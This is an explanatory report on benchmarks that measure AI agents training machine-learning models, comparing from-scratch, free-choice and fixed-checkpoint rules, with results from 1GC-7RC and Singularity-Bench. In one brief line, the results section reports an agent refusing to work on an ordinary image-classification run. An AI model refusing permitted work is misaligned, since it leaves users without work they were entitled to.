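# Training from scratch or reusing pretrained checkpoints: what benchmarks of machine-learning agents measure

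## What these benchmarks test, and what pretrained weights are

A benchmark of machine-learning agents is a set of tasks in which an AI system has to build a machine-learning model. The agent, a language model with software that lets it run commands and edit files, receives a dataset and a goal. It works for minutes or hours without step-by-step human help, then submits either a model it has trained or that model's predictions, and a program scores the result. Many of the tasks come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents.

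Chan and colleagues built their benchmark to understand how far automated engineers could speed up AI research, and AI companies now read such results for the same purpose. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex (2025), the safety document that accompanies the model's release, lists a 30-task version of MLE-bench under the heading "AI Self-Improvement". OpenAI also treats AI self-improvement as a formal risk category with thresholds, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the "High" level. AI companies have already automated some of this work. The Decoder (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, reported that one GPT-5.6 model post-trained another. Post-training is the stage that turns a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into one that follows instructions.

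How well a benchmark score measures this kind of research ability depends heavily on whether the agent's training run started from scratch or from a pretrained checkpoint, as the example of a single run shows.

### One run, from dataset to score

One of the 75 MLE-bench tasks is to tell dogs from cats in photographs. The agent starts in a sealed-off workspace with folders of labeled and unlabeled photographs and a written description of the task and its metric, the formula that turns predictions into a score. It also has a deadline and a graphics processor (GPU), the chip on which most model training runs. Chan and colleagues allow 24 hours with one Nvidia A10. *MLExpert* (2026) gives agents 12 hours and a much faster H200 on a 22-task subset of the same benchmark, while *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 40 to 120 minutes on one A100. The harness is the software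 that launches the agent, enforces the limits and scores the submission.

The agent reads the description, inspects the data, writes a training script and runs it. It keeps some of the labeled photographs out of training and tests the model on them to get a validation score. Then it changes something and runs the script again. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reproduces part of such a session, from a task about tweets. The agent's best validation score was 0.7199 on the Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between prediction and correct answer from 0 to 1. The agent refreshed its pseudo-labels (a model's guesses for unlabeled examples, which the agent reuses as extra training data) and trained for four passes through the data instead of three. The score rose by 0.0013 to 0.7212, so the agent registered its fifth submission.

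Agents submit different things in different benchmarks. In MLE-bench, the agent submits a file of predictions for the unlabeled test examples. It can use a tool to check the file's format, but the tool gives no score. In 1GC-7RC, the agent submits saved models, which the harness loads and scores with its own locked script. In both cases, the scoring data should be held out, meaning that the agent has neither trained on it nor used it to choose between versions. Kampa and colleagues meet this standard on three of their seven tasks. They score the other four on validation data that the agent can consult during the run, which tends to overstate the performance of an agent that has tried many variants.

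A raw score is hard to interpret without a reference. Chan and colleagues compare each submission with the human leaderboard of the original competition and award bronze, silver and gold medals by Kaggle's thresholds. Kampa and colleagues measure improvement over a baseline, which is the score of a simple training script that every agent receives at the start. In benchmarks that start from an existing model, the baseline can also be that model's score before the agent modifies it.

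### The agent's model and the trained model

Every such run involves two models. In the tweet session, the language model inside the agent was GLM 5.2, which wrote the commands and read the results. It was training DeBERTa-v3-large, a much smaller text model that Microsoft released, and the validation scores of 0.7199 and 0.7212 were DeBERTa's. From here on, "trained model" means the model that the agent builds and submits.

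The language model inside the agent has always been trained extensively before the run begins, since it could not write a training script otherwise. The run does not change it, so a benchmark's rule about which trained weights an agent may start from (its weights rule) applies only to the model the agent trains. An agent "starting from scratch" can still draw on what its language model learned from textbooks, papers and code.

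Benchmark designers need a rule that separates the agent from the model that makes the predictions, because a capable language model could sometimes skip the engineering and answer the test questions itself. Chan and colleagues require that predictions come from "a model separate from the agent" and forbid the agent to write them from its own knowledge of the world. They say they worry that the language model may have memorized the labels of a public dataset.

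### Weights, checkpoints and pretraining

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an answer by passing it through layers of arithmetic. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. Before training, the weights are random, and so are the network's answers. Training feeds the network labeled examples in small batches, measures how wrong its answers are and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A checkpoint is a saved file of the weights, which other people can load and then use as is or train further.

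*Image classification*, a 2025 chapter of the textbook Deep Learning with Python, trains networks to tell dogs from cats, using several starting points. It uses 2,000 photographs for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for the final test. The first network is small, with about 1.6 million weights, and is trained from scratch, meaning that its weights start out random. It reaches 78.6% accuracy on the test photographs. Its main problem is overfitting. Accuracy on the training photographs climbs to nearly 100% while accuracy on the validation photographs stalls around 80%, a sign that the network is memorizing its examples. The chapter then applies two standard remedies. It flips, rotates and zooms the training photographs at random, so that the network never trains on exactly the same picture twice, and it adds dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.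 Together they raise the test accuracy to 83.9%. The textbook estimates that further tuning might reach 90%, but that going higher would be hard with so few photographs.

The second approach begins with a checkpoint of a larger network called Xception. This network has already been through pretraining, a first round of training on a large and general dataset. Here the dataset was ImageNet, 1.4 million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories. There are two common ways to reuse such a checkpoint:

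- With frozen features, the pretrained weights stay as they are. The programmer removes the layers that sorted pictures into ImageNet's categories, runs the new photographs through the rest, and trains a small new classifier on the numbers that come out. One pass through the data takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. Test accuracy is 98.1%.
- Fine-tuning goes on to train the pretrained weights as well, on data for the new task. The new classifier has to be trained first and the later steps have to be very small, because large changes would destroy what the network learned in pretraining. Test accuracy is 98.6%.

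The half-point difference between these two results is within the run-to-run variation described in the textbook. The gap of about fifteen points over the better from-scratch network is far too large to be explained that way, but it is also larger than the benefit pretraining gives in general. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so the checkpoint already held, in the textbook's words, "the exact knowledge required for the task at hand". Xception is also deeper than the small network, so some of the gain may come from its architecture, the arrangement of its layers.

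The *Fine-Tuning* chapter of another textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning*, removes the second difficulty by training the same architecture twice on 2,000 pictures of hot dogs and other foods. The network reaches 91.9% accuracy from an ImageNet checkpoint and 84.3% from random weights. The book runs the comparison in four software libraries, and the checkpoint is ahead in all of them, by 7.6 to 15.5 points. These figures also favor the checkpoint, because ImageNet has a hot dog category and five or six passes through the data may be too few for a network with random weights to catch up.

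### What a checkpoint carries

Pretrained weights help because the network has already learned to detect useful features. The early layers of an image network learn to detect edges, colors and textures, and later layers learn more abstract things such as a cat's ear. Learning all of these takes a great many pictures. A network that starts from random weights has to learn them from the 2,000 photographs available, while a pretrained one only needs to learn how they relate to the new question. An agent that starts from a checkpoint therefore benefits from data and computation that it did not use itself.

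Collecting the data behind a checkpoint can cost far more than reusing the checkpoint. Dive into Deep Learning puts the cost of collecting ImageNet at millions of dollars in research funding. In Chilamkurthy (2017), *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial*, the checkpoint is a 44.7-megabyte download, and 35 seconds of fine-tuning on about 120 pictures each of ants and bees produce a model that tells them apart with 96.1% accuracy. That accuracy may be inflated, because the ant and bee pictures are a small subset of ImageNet and the checkpoint may have been trained on some of the test pictures. Prior exposure of a checkpoint or an agent to test data or its solutions is called contamination.

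The imbalance is even greater with language models. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes pretraining as the most resource-intensive way to produce a checkpoint, one that only a small number of organizations typically undertake. Everyone else starts from what those organizations release. A checkpoint can also derive from more models than its name suggests. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, and in merging, someone combines the weights of several trained models into one file without further training. An agent that downloads the resulting checkpoint reuses the training that went into all of those models.

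### Equal scores from unequal starts

Suppose two agents each reach 90% accuracy on the 2,000 dog and cat images, so a results table that lists only accuracy would rank them equally. The first started from random weights. According to the textbook, 90% is about the best possible from that start, so the agent must have chosen a sensible architecture, noticed the overfitting and found good ways to counter it. The second started from the Xception checkpoint, and something went wrong in its work, because a plain classifier on frozen features reaches 98%.

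A higher score can mislead in the same way. The agent that loads Xception and trains two small layers beats the agent that raises a from-scratch network from 78.6% to 83.9%, but most of its lead comes from the weights it downloaded. Finding a suitable checkpoint and adapting it well is ordinary professional practice. According to the course notes Chilamkurthy quotes, "very few people train an entire Convolutional Network from scratch". But finding and adapting a checkpoint is a different skill from designing and training a network without one, so readers need to know the agent's starting point before they can treat its score as evidence of either skill.

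A benchmark's weights rule determines which weights an agent may start from, and it takes three main forms. Kampa and colleagues require from-scratch training on six of their seven tasks to emphasize what they call the agent's "intrinsic ML knowledge". Much of that knowledge consists of recipes, which are combinations of architecture, optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights), data handling and settings known to work for a type of task. MLE-bench consists of free-choice tasks, in which the agent may use any checkpoint it can obtain. In a fixed-checkpoint task, every agent receives the same checkpoint or short list of checkpoints and may use no others.

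A single benchmark can have different rules about pretrained weights for different tasks. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can build the systems behind the next generation of agents. In one task, the agent has 12 hours on four GPUs to design and train a language model without pretrained weights. In another, it has the same time and hardware but starts from Llama-3.2-1B, a small base model from Meta, and has to prepare it for a later round of training that is the same for every agent. In the second task, a difference between two agents' results can't come from one having downloaded a better model, unless there was model substitution, which means submitting a ready-made model instead of one trained from the permitted start. Both results still depend heavily on Meta's pretraining.

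## Choosing which skill the score should measure

A benchmark's rule on pretrained weights determines which decisions the agent makes and which were already made by whoever trained the checkpoint it downloads. The designer therefore has to know which skill the score should measure, and has to choose the rule before the tasks, the time limit or the metric. A benchmark is valid when differences between its scores come from differences in that skill. Organizers of machine-learning contests for people faced the same choice years before anyone benchmarked agents, and much of the evidence on what each rule rewards comes from them.

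### What each rule leaves to the agent

- In **from-scratch training**, the agent first chooses an architecture that suits the type and amount of data. It then sets the scale of the random weights (the initialization), so that signals neither fade nor explode on their way through the layers. It picks an optimizer and a schedule, which is the plan for shrinking the training steps over time. It adds regularization, the general name for remedies against overfitting such as dropout. Finally it fits all of this to the time limit, because a larger network gets through fewer examples per hour.
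- In a **free-choice task**, the agent has to find candidate checkpoints and judge how well each one fits the task. It then decides how to adapt the best one, through frozen features or fine-tuning, and whether to combine several.
- In a **fixed-checkpoint task**, the agent chooses the training data, the training method and the point at which to stop, before the model overfits or loses what it learned in pretraining.

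Training from scratch can include a pretraining stage. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (Bruintjes, Lengyel and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that banned all outside data and weights. The winners of its object-detection event pretrained their network on synthetic pictures made by recombining pairs of the supplied ones. The contest allowed this because everything the network learned still came from the supplied data.

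### One task under three rules

Kampa and colleagues set one task on TinyImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 categories. The agent has 120 minutes and 100,000 training photographs, and the harness scores its model on 10,000 others. The supplied script trains a small convolutional network that classifies 34.3% correctly. Kampa and colleagues run the task only from random weights, so the other two columns below describe hypothetical versions.

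| Decision | Random weights | Any checkpoint | Same checkpoint for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Agent designs it for 64-pixel pictures | Comes with the chosen checkpoint | Comes with the supplied checkpoint |
| Starting weights | Agent sets the scale of random numbers | Agent searches and compares | No decision |
| Picture size | Usually 64 pixels | Agent weighs enlarging pictures to suit the checkpoint | Same |
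| Training | Long run, large steps that shrink as time runs out | Short run with small steps, or only a new classifier | Same |
| Main risk | Memorizing 500 pictures per category | Choosing a poorly matched checkpoint | Destroying useful pretrained weights |
| Combining models | Agent must train each one | Agent can mix different checkpoints | Agent can mix differently tuned copies |

Choosing an architecture is hard when the images are small. Many standard image networks shrink a picture 32-fold on each side, which reduces a 224-pixel photograph to a 7-by-7 grid of features but a 64-pixel one to only 2-by-2. An agent that uses such a network on small images without removing some of the early shrinking loses most of the detail.

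This problem almost disappears when the agent can choose freely, because it can enlarge the pictures and use a pretrained network. TinyImageNet is a cut-down ImageNet, so an agent that knows this could download a checkpoint that already sorts photographs into ImageNet's categories and might hardly need to train it. For X-rays or satellite pictures, the best starting point is less obvious, so finding it would take more judgment.

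The fixed-checkpoint version also removes the search. If the harness supplies one general-purpose vision network, the agent still has to decide how many layers to retrain, how large the steps should be and when to stop. It has little say over data, since the photographs come with the task. In other fixed-checkpoint tasks, data is the central decision. The *Singularity-Bench* task that starts from Llama-3.2-1B gives the agent about 700 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, mathematics, code and chat, far more than it can use in 12 hours. The agent has to choose a mixture, and every hour it spends testing mixtures leaves one less for the main training run.

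### Random weights and built-in knowledge

The best argument for training from scratch, with random initial weights, is that everything the trained model can do comes from the task's data and the agent's choices during the run. Kampa and colleagues want to test "intrinsic ML knowledge", which covers architectures, loss functions, optimizers and training dynamics. An agent that downloads a good checkpoint can get by with much less of this knowledge.

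The VIPriors challenges, computer-vision contests that ran from 2020 to 2023, show what people do when pretrained checkpoints are banned. In the image classification event, entrants received 50 training photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The organizers imposed the ban "to encourage new and creative ideas" (Lengyel, Bruintjes and colleagues, 2022, *VIPriors 2*). They hoped entrants would build knowledge about images into their networks, for example that an object stays the same object when it moves across the picture.

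Bruintjes and colleagues found that successful entries combined many networks and relied on heavy augmentation (altering the training images), and that few owed their success to new methods based on prior knowledge. The exception was the segmentation event, in which entrants outlined basketball players and the ball, and where a new method of that kind won every year. *A Strong Baseline for the VIPriors Data-Efficient Image Classification Challenge* (2021) describes a more typical approach, which used a deep network, modern augmentation, thorough tuning of the settings and an ensemble that averages the predictions of several networks. A designer who bans checkpoints therefore can't assume that high scores will come from inventiveness. They may come from patient tuning or, if the entrant is an agent, from recalling a memorized recipe.

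The ban also changes which architectures work well. *2nd Place Solution for ICCV 2021 VIPriors Image Classification Challenge* (2022) calls the Swin Transformer, a popular image architecture, "infeasible" with so little data and no pretraining. That was one team's judgment, and the highest-scoring entry in the event's history included transformers in its ensemble. Still, an agent that picks the architecture most practitioners would fine-tune may do badly when training from random weights, and its low score would be little evidence of how well it uses checkpoints.

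By contrast, the data limit in BabyLM, a contest in training language models on about as much text as a child hears, rewarded a choice of architecture. In its first year the two strict tracks allowed 10 million or 100 million words, and *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) barred pretrained models "for any purpose". The best models overall used LTG-BERT, an architecture that combines several recent improvements to the transformer. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that they outscored Llama 2, a model trained on trillions of words, on the contest's own tests.

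BabyLM's entrants get equal amounts of data, but in 2024 the organizers found that those who used more computing power tended to score higher. The following year they limited how much text a model could process, counting repeats, which in most cases means ten passes through the data. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that well-funded groups otherwise have a significant advantage. Agent benchmarks that give every agent the same GPU and deadline avoid most of this problem.

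A second difficulty was deciding what counts as outside help. The first BabyLM rules excluded even grammar-parsing software trained on other text. After many questions from participants, the organizers allowed such tools in the loosest track, provided that their training text counted toward the 100 million words. In *BabyLM Turns 3*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) added a track for learning from a teacher model. The 2026 rules fold that track into the strict ones. A teacher from an approved list may write text for the student or grade its output, and any text the teacher writes counts toward the student's word limit. The student may not have access to the teacher's weights or word probabilities. The question of outside help is more pressing for a benchmark of agents, because the agent's own language model could write training examples for a model that starts from random weights.

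The main objection to from-scratch training is that few practitioners work this way. The VIPriors organizers concede that their ban may be "overly restrictive", since people with little data can often get more elsewhere. Their winners also finished about 15 percentage points behind the leaders of comparable large-scale benchmarks, a gap the organizers attribute largely to the shortage of data. One reply is that a test can isolate part of a job without copying all of it. Another is that some work does begin from random weights, such as pretraining new language models. The objection is strongest for photographs and ordinary text, where good checkpoints are plentiful, and weaker for tables of numbers, where AutoDL contest entrants seldom reused pretrained models.

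### Free choice and ordinary practice

Someone who hands an agent a dataset usually wants the best model they can get. They would not want the agent to ignore a free checkpoint and spend a day training a worse model. A free-choice task measures how well the agent handles the whole process, from finding a starting point to delivering a working model, so its score should predict usefulness on similar jobs better than a from-scratch score does.

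AutoDL, a contest that ended in 2020, shows how strongly practice favors reusing pretrained models. Entrants submitted programs that had to train a classifier on unfamiliar data without human help, in 20 minutes per dataset. Under the rules in AutoDL's *Automated Deep Learning without ANY human intervention*, submitting a pretrained model was "not explicitly forbidden" but was discouraged, and entrants had to disclose it. But the organizers also supplied pretrained weights for text, and the rules did not count the time a program spent loading weights toward the 20 minutes.

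Liu, Pavao and colleagues report in *Winning solutions and post-challenge analyses of the ChaLearn AutoDL challenge 2019* (2022) that the leading teams built their entries on pretrained networks. After the challenge, the winning team, DeepWisdom, reran its program on images, video and speech with networks trained from scratch. The pretrained versions learned faster and reached higher accuracy. The scoring probably widened the difference, because it rewarded good predictions early in each run.

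Entrants in other contests have argued that free choice is fair as well as practical. One contest's rules banned pretrained models "to ensure a fair comparison". In *Pretrained weights?*, an entrant, agaldran (2023), replied that it was hard to see what was unfair about weights that everyone can download. Ten days later, alvaroparicio (2023) announced in *Update on usage of pre-trained models* that open-source models were now allowed. Some organizers allow pretrained models only under certain conditions. The organizers of a DrivenData contest told a contestant, de Heer, that a model must have been openly available when the contest began and must not have been trained on the contest's answers. The NeurIPS CellSeg challenge's *Competition Rules* required entrants to post links to their models on a public forum by a deadline.

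Even when checkpoints are public, critics can argue that the score measures the downloaded network more than the agent. The usual reply is that choosing a checkpoint well takes machine-learning knowledge. This holds only if choosing is difficult and some methods of choosing work better than others.

### How hard it is to pick a checkpoint

The sure way to find the best checkpoint is to fine-tune every candidate, with several settings for each, and compare the results. At ten minutes per candidate, testing 100 checkpoints would take almost 17 of the 24 hours that an MLE-bench agent has. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, already held more than 300,000 models in August 2023, according to *Towards Fundamentally Scalable Model Selection* (Wang, Zhuang and Lyu, 2024).

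Researchers have therefore looked for transferability metrics, quick scores that predict how well a model will do on a new task before anyone fine-tunes it. Meng, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model is Efficient Multimodal Multitask Model Selector*, give their general form. For model *m*,

T_m = Σ_n log p(y_n | x_n; θ_m, h_m)

Here x_n is an example from the new task and y_n its correct label. θ_m stands for the layers that extract features and h_m for the part that turns features into a label. The sum is high when the model's features make the correct labels look probable. The metrics differ in how they estimate that probability:

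- LEEP runs the new pictures through the model's original classifier and counts which old categories go with which new labels. If pictures labeled "ferry" mostly come out as "boat", the old categories are informative. LEEP uses these counts as a makeshift classifier and scores how well it does. It works only for models that come with a classifier.
- LogME drops the old categories and estimates how well a linear formula could predict the new labels from the model's features. It therefore also covers models that never had a classifier, and tasks where the answer is a number.
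- EMMS, the method that Meng and colleagues propose, extends the idea to captions and answers to questions. It converts each label into a list of numbers with the help of other pretrained models, then measures how well a linear formula predicts those numbers. On image recognition it performed 9.0% better than a version of LogME with the same converted labels and ran about five times as fast.

These metrics still require running every candidate on every new task. Wang and colleagues avoid this by recording once, for each model, which features of a single public reference model it reproduces. For a new task, their program identifies which reference features matter and finds models that have them. In tests on a pool of 100 vision models, it usually picked models competitive with the best in the pool.

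AutoDL provides a small test of whether choosing a configuration to suit the dataset improves results. The team automl_freiburg prepared several training configurations and built a selector that chose among them from a description of the dataset. With default settings, the selector beat both a random pick and the configuration with the best average record on all four image and video datasets. A tuned version did worse, apparently because the team had only eight datasets to tune it on. The test covered only four datasets, and the selector chose training configurations rather than checkpoints, but choosing a checkpoint is a similar problem.

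Choosing a checkpoint to download can take skill, depending on the task, so the critic is wrong to treat a download as no work at all. Picking an ImageNet network for TinyImageNet takes very little skill, but finding the right starting point for an unusual kind of microscope image takes a good deal. A designer who lets agents choose any checkpoint and wants the score to measure how well they choose needs tasks without an obvious match.

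### The same checkpoint for everyone

On tasks where pretrained models are normal, starting every agent from the same checkpoint gives the cleanest comparison of training skill, because no agent can win by downloading a better model.

The designer can also narrow the task to a single technique. Another *Singularity-Bench* task supplies a language model and requires agents to improve its programming through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training favors the attempts that a checker accepts. Agents may not train the model on worked examples or another model's outputs. They still decide how to divide four GPUs between making attempts and learning from them, which largely determines how many updates fit into 12 hours. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) go further with a task on recognizing new categories of pictures from a few examples. They freeze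 the network that extracts the features, so agents can improve only the method that classifies pictures from those features. They also supply working code, arguing that a good idea can otherwise fail because of a programming error.

The drawback of giving every agent the same strong checkpoint is that it may account for so much of their performance that their scores end up close together. *Towards Automated Deep Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern in an earlier AutoDL contest on text, where the best and worst of the top ten entrants scored close together on many datasets. The organizers suggest that the pretrained word representations they gave everyone let "even weak classifiers" do fairly well. They did not test that explanation, and the datasets may just have been easy. A designer can reduce the risk by supplying a checkpoint that is still poor at the skill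 in question, such as a small base model for a mathematics task, which leaves room for good training to raise the score.

A result from one checkpoint may also fail to carry over to another, since a data mixture that suits a small model from Meta may not suit a different one. Offering a short list of allowed checkpoints reduces this problem a little and still tests some of the skill of choosing one. In a contest that Mohanty describes in *Allowance of Pre-trained Model*, entrants could use only the models in torchvision, a standard software library. An organizer posting as sslad2021 (2021) instead limited the pretraining data, allowing weights trained on ImageNet but not those trained on COCO, an object-detection dataset.

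Kampa and colleagues give agents one task, labeling every pixel of a photograph, and supply two vision networks with pretrained weights. They do this because they consider it infeasible to train a competitive model from scratch in 80 minutes. Agents may use both networks, either or neither. Because an agent can try both, choosing between them takes far less judgment than searching a public catalog.

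## Setting tasks that start from random weights

Six of the seven tasks in 1GC-7RC start from random weights. The benchmark's results, which Kampa and colleagues published in May 2026, show how much a from-scratch score depends on the time limit, the baseline and how the designer averages the tasks.

### Seven tasks on one graphics card

For each run, the harness creates a fresh folder with the dataset, a task description, the baseline script and the locked scoring script. The agent has no internet access and may not install software. It writes its own training scripts and saves the models it considers worth scoring. When the agent stops or runs out of time, the harness takes the saved model with the best recorded score and scores it again outside the agent's folder.

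Kampa and colleagues tested seven agents, each named after its language model: Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6+. All seven models now have successors. Each agent attempted each task five times, for a total of 245 runs. The table gives average scores for three of the agents, and its last column gives Opus 4.7's improvement over the baseline as a fraction of the baseline.

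| Task and time limit | Metric | Baseline | Opus 4.7 | GPT 5.5 | Qwen 3.6+ | Gain of Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next character of Shakespeare, 40 min | Bits per character (lower is better) | 3.438 | 2.086 | 2.096 | 2.297 | 0.393 |
| Classify small photographs, 120 min | Accuracy | 0.343 | 0.690 | 0.664 | 0.561 | 1.011 |
| Label every pixel, pretrained weights supplied, 80 min | Overlap with correct labels | 0.660 | 0.807 | 0.786 | 0.626 | 0.223 |
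| Find molecules that inhibit HIV, 60 min | AUROC | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.778 | 0.771 | 0.098 |
| Predict forest type from a table, 40 min | Accuracy | 0.806 | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 0.204 |
| Forecast transformer temperatures, 40 min | Squared error (lower is better) | 0.384 | 0.376 | 0.380 | 0.388 | 0.021 |
| Sort news articles by topic, 40 min | Accuracy | 0.793 | 0.921 | 0.932 | 0.897 | 0.162 |
| Average gain | | | 0.302 | 0.287 | 0.188 | |

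AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a molecule that inhibits HIV above one that doesn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. In the forecasting task, "transformers" means electrical transformers.

### What separated the agents

On five of the seven tasks, Kampa and colleagues attribute the winning run's lead to a single training detail that the other agents missed. In the forecasting task, Kimi K2.6 kept the baseline's simple linear model but trained it to minimize absolute instead of squared errors, and added the validation data to the training data. Its best run scored 0.369, better than the 0.375 published for a more complex network. In the news task, GPT 5.5 combined a character-level neural network with an older kind of classifier based on word frequencies, while the other agents used only neural networks.

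Each of these wins is the best of five runs, so the finding is weaker than it sounds. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.385 on the forecasting task, slightly worse than the untouched baseline, so it did not reliably repeat what worked in its best run. GPT 5.5 wins four tasks by best run, but by average it ties with Opus 4.7 for the lead at three each. All four of GPT 5.5's wins came from combining several models into one submission. It typically trained two to four small models side by side, merged them and stopped, using only half of its time on average.

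Agents that launched more training scripts tended to score lower. Qwen 3.6+ averaged about 13 scripts per task and Opus 4.7 about 8. In one run on the molecule task, Qwen launched 36 scripts that all varied the settings of the same standard network, whereas Opus 4.7 usually tried three to seven different designs and then refined one. The correlation is based on only seven agents and may partly reflect the strength of their language models, since the weaker models also launched more scripts. Still, it gives designers a reason not to treat the number of experiments as a sign of research skill.

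Kampa and colleagues also found that a well-tuned older architecture often beat a modern one that the agent had no time to train properly. On the Shakespeare task, the Kimi and Qwen agents used the components of recent language models, while the Anthropic and OpenAI agents kept an older design and tuned it more carefully. Qwen's 24-layer network did no better than Kimi K2.6's 8-layer one. The two best averages came from the older design, but Kimi K2.6's modern network narrowly beat Opus 4.6's older-style network and clearly beat Sonnet 4.6's. Matching model size to the available time seems to have mattered more than the age of the components.

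### How the baseline weights the average

To get one number per agent, Kampa and colleagues average the gains over the seven tasks:

Aggregate = (1/7) Σ_t g_t, where g_t = (score_t − baseline_t) / baseline_t

When lower scores are better, the two terms in the numerator are swapped. Opus 4.7's seven gains are 0.393, 1.011, 0.223, 0.098, 0.204, 0.021 and 0.162, which average 0.302. The 1.011 gain on image classification is nearly half of their total of about 2.11.

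Image classification contributes so much to the aggregate because its baseline is weak. The supplied script makes only five passes through the photographs, but an agent has two hours and can probably gain a lot just by letting the script run longer. A published network trained from scratch on the same photographs classifies 62.7% of them correctly. With that network as the baseline, Opus 4.7's gain on the task would be 0.100 instead of 1.011, its aggregate would drop to 0.172, and image classification would supply about a twelfth of that aggregate. The forecasting task's baseline, by contrast, is already close to the published result, so good work adds almost nothing to the score, and three of the seven agents averaged worse than the script they were given.

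The formula also limits how much each task can contribute. A perfect forest classifier would have a relative gain of 0.241 over its baseline of 0.806, which would add 0.03 to the aggregate. A perfect photograph classifier would add 0.27. An agent that excels at tables therefore gets much less credit than one that excels at photographs, although nobody decided that photographs should count for more.

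Opus 4.7 ranks above GPT 5.5, 0.302 to 0.287, but about three quarters of that lead comes from a difference of 2.6 percentage points in image classification. GPT 5.5's five results on that task had a standard deviation of 5.2 points, so the difference could easily be luck.

Six of the 245 runs failed to produce a valid score. Three failed because a speed-up tool had renamed the weights in the saved file and the harness couldn't load it. In one image classification run, Opus 4.7 refused to work. Kampa and colleagues report these failures but leave them out of the averages, so a failed run doesn't lower an agent's average. If each failure counted as zero gain, Opus 4.7 would fall to about 0.273 and GPT 5.5, which had no failures, would take first place. *Singularity-Bench*, by contrast, gives a failed task a score of zero.

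A designer can avoid much of this by letting the baseline script use the full time limit and by publishing each task's scores next to the aggregate. Averaging each agent's rank across tasks would keep one weak baseline from dominating the aggregate, although it would treat a tiny lead like a large one.

### Visible scoring data and repeated runs

Kampa and colleagues want the score to reflect knowledge of machine learning. But on the four tasks where the agent can see the scoring data (Shakespeare, photographs, segmentation and news), it can also raise its score by keeping whichever variant happens to suit those examples.

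With 10,000 photographs, chance moves an accuracy near 69% by about half a percentage point. Picking the best of five equally good models would then inflate the score by roughly half a point, or less if the models make similar mistakes. That is negligible next to Opus 4.7's 35-point gain over the baseline, but similar in size to its 0.8-point lead over Sonnet 4.6. The visible scores are therefore good evidence that agents can improve a weak script, but poor evidence about which of two similar agents knows more. The other three tasks show that hiding the scoring data would fix this with little downside.

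Five runs per agent are also too few to rank agents that are close together. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured how much identical runs differ on one task. The agent gets a working program that predicts flight delays and edits the code to improve it. The program uses XGBoost, which builds many decision trees and uses no pretrained model, and is scored on one million flights that no agent sees. They combined three agent programs with two language models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. A typical pairing's results had a standard deviation of 0.0107 AUROC, while the averages of the best and worst pairings were 0.0095 apart. A comparison based on three runs each put the weaker pairing ahead 28 to 44% of the time. They estimated that telling the pairings apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

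The spread on a flight-delay task may not match the spread on photographs or text. But most of the proprietary agents in 1GC-7RC have aggregates between 0.281 and 0.302, and five runs are too few to rank them. The gap between these agents and Qwen 3.6+ and Kimi K2.5, which score about 0.19, is more credible.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also scored the finished programs on flights from the following year, and only a third of the improvement remained. The agents had tuned their programs to one year, even though the scoring flights were hidden from them. Hidden data from the same source guards against choosing a program that scored well by luck, but it can't show whether an improvement will last.

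### Twelve hours on four GPUs

The pre-training task in *Singularity-Bench* (November 2026) gives the agent far more computing power, with 12 hours on four GB300s, Nvidia chips much faster than the A100. The agent starts with a basic training program and about 8 million web documents, and chooses the architecture, model size, optimizer and numerical precision. The harness then measures the trained model's perplexity, or how uncertain it is about the next token, on 4,007 private documents. A perplexity of 13 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. Perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way, so every agent has to use the same tokenizer.

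The human-built reference follows the published recipe of OLMo 2, an open language model, under the same hardware and time limits as the agents, and reaches a perplexity of 14.17. Four of the eleven agents achieved lower (better) perplexities: Opus 5.5 (12.77), Opus 5 (12.89), GPT-6.1 Sol (13.33) and Kimi K3 (13.60). The three best agents trained smaller models than the reference, on less text. Opus 5.5 trained a model with 1.15 billion weights on 21.6 billion tokens, while the reference has 1.49 billion weights and was trained on 31.4 billion tokens. Opus 5.5's model needed about half as much computation to train.

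*Singularity-Bench* reports that the agents differed mainly in how much computation they got out of the chips. The supplied software couldn't generate optimized programs for the GB300. Five agents patched it and trained at 795 to 923 trillion operations per second on each chip, while five others trained without the optimized programs at 307 to 513 trillion. The five best models were the five trained with the most computation.

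The amount of computation doesn't fully explain the results. An agent built on GLM 5.3 and one built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used almost the same amount, and their models ended up at 14.81 and 20.67. GPT-6.1 Sol used more than any other agent but finished third. It fixed the size of its model before measuring how fast the chips could train, and it used AdamW, a long-established optimizer. GLM 5.3 in this run and both Opus agents used a newer one called Muon. No experiment isolates the effect of any of these choices, but a good plan for using the computation clearly helped.

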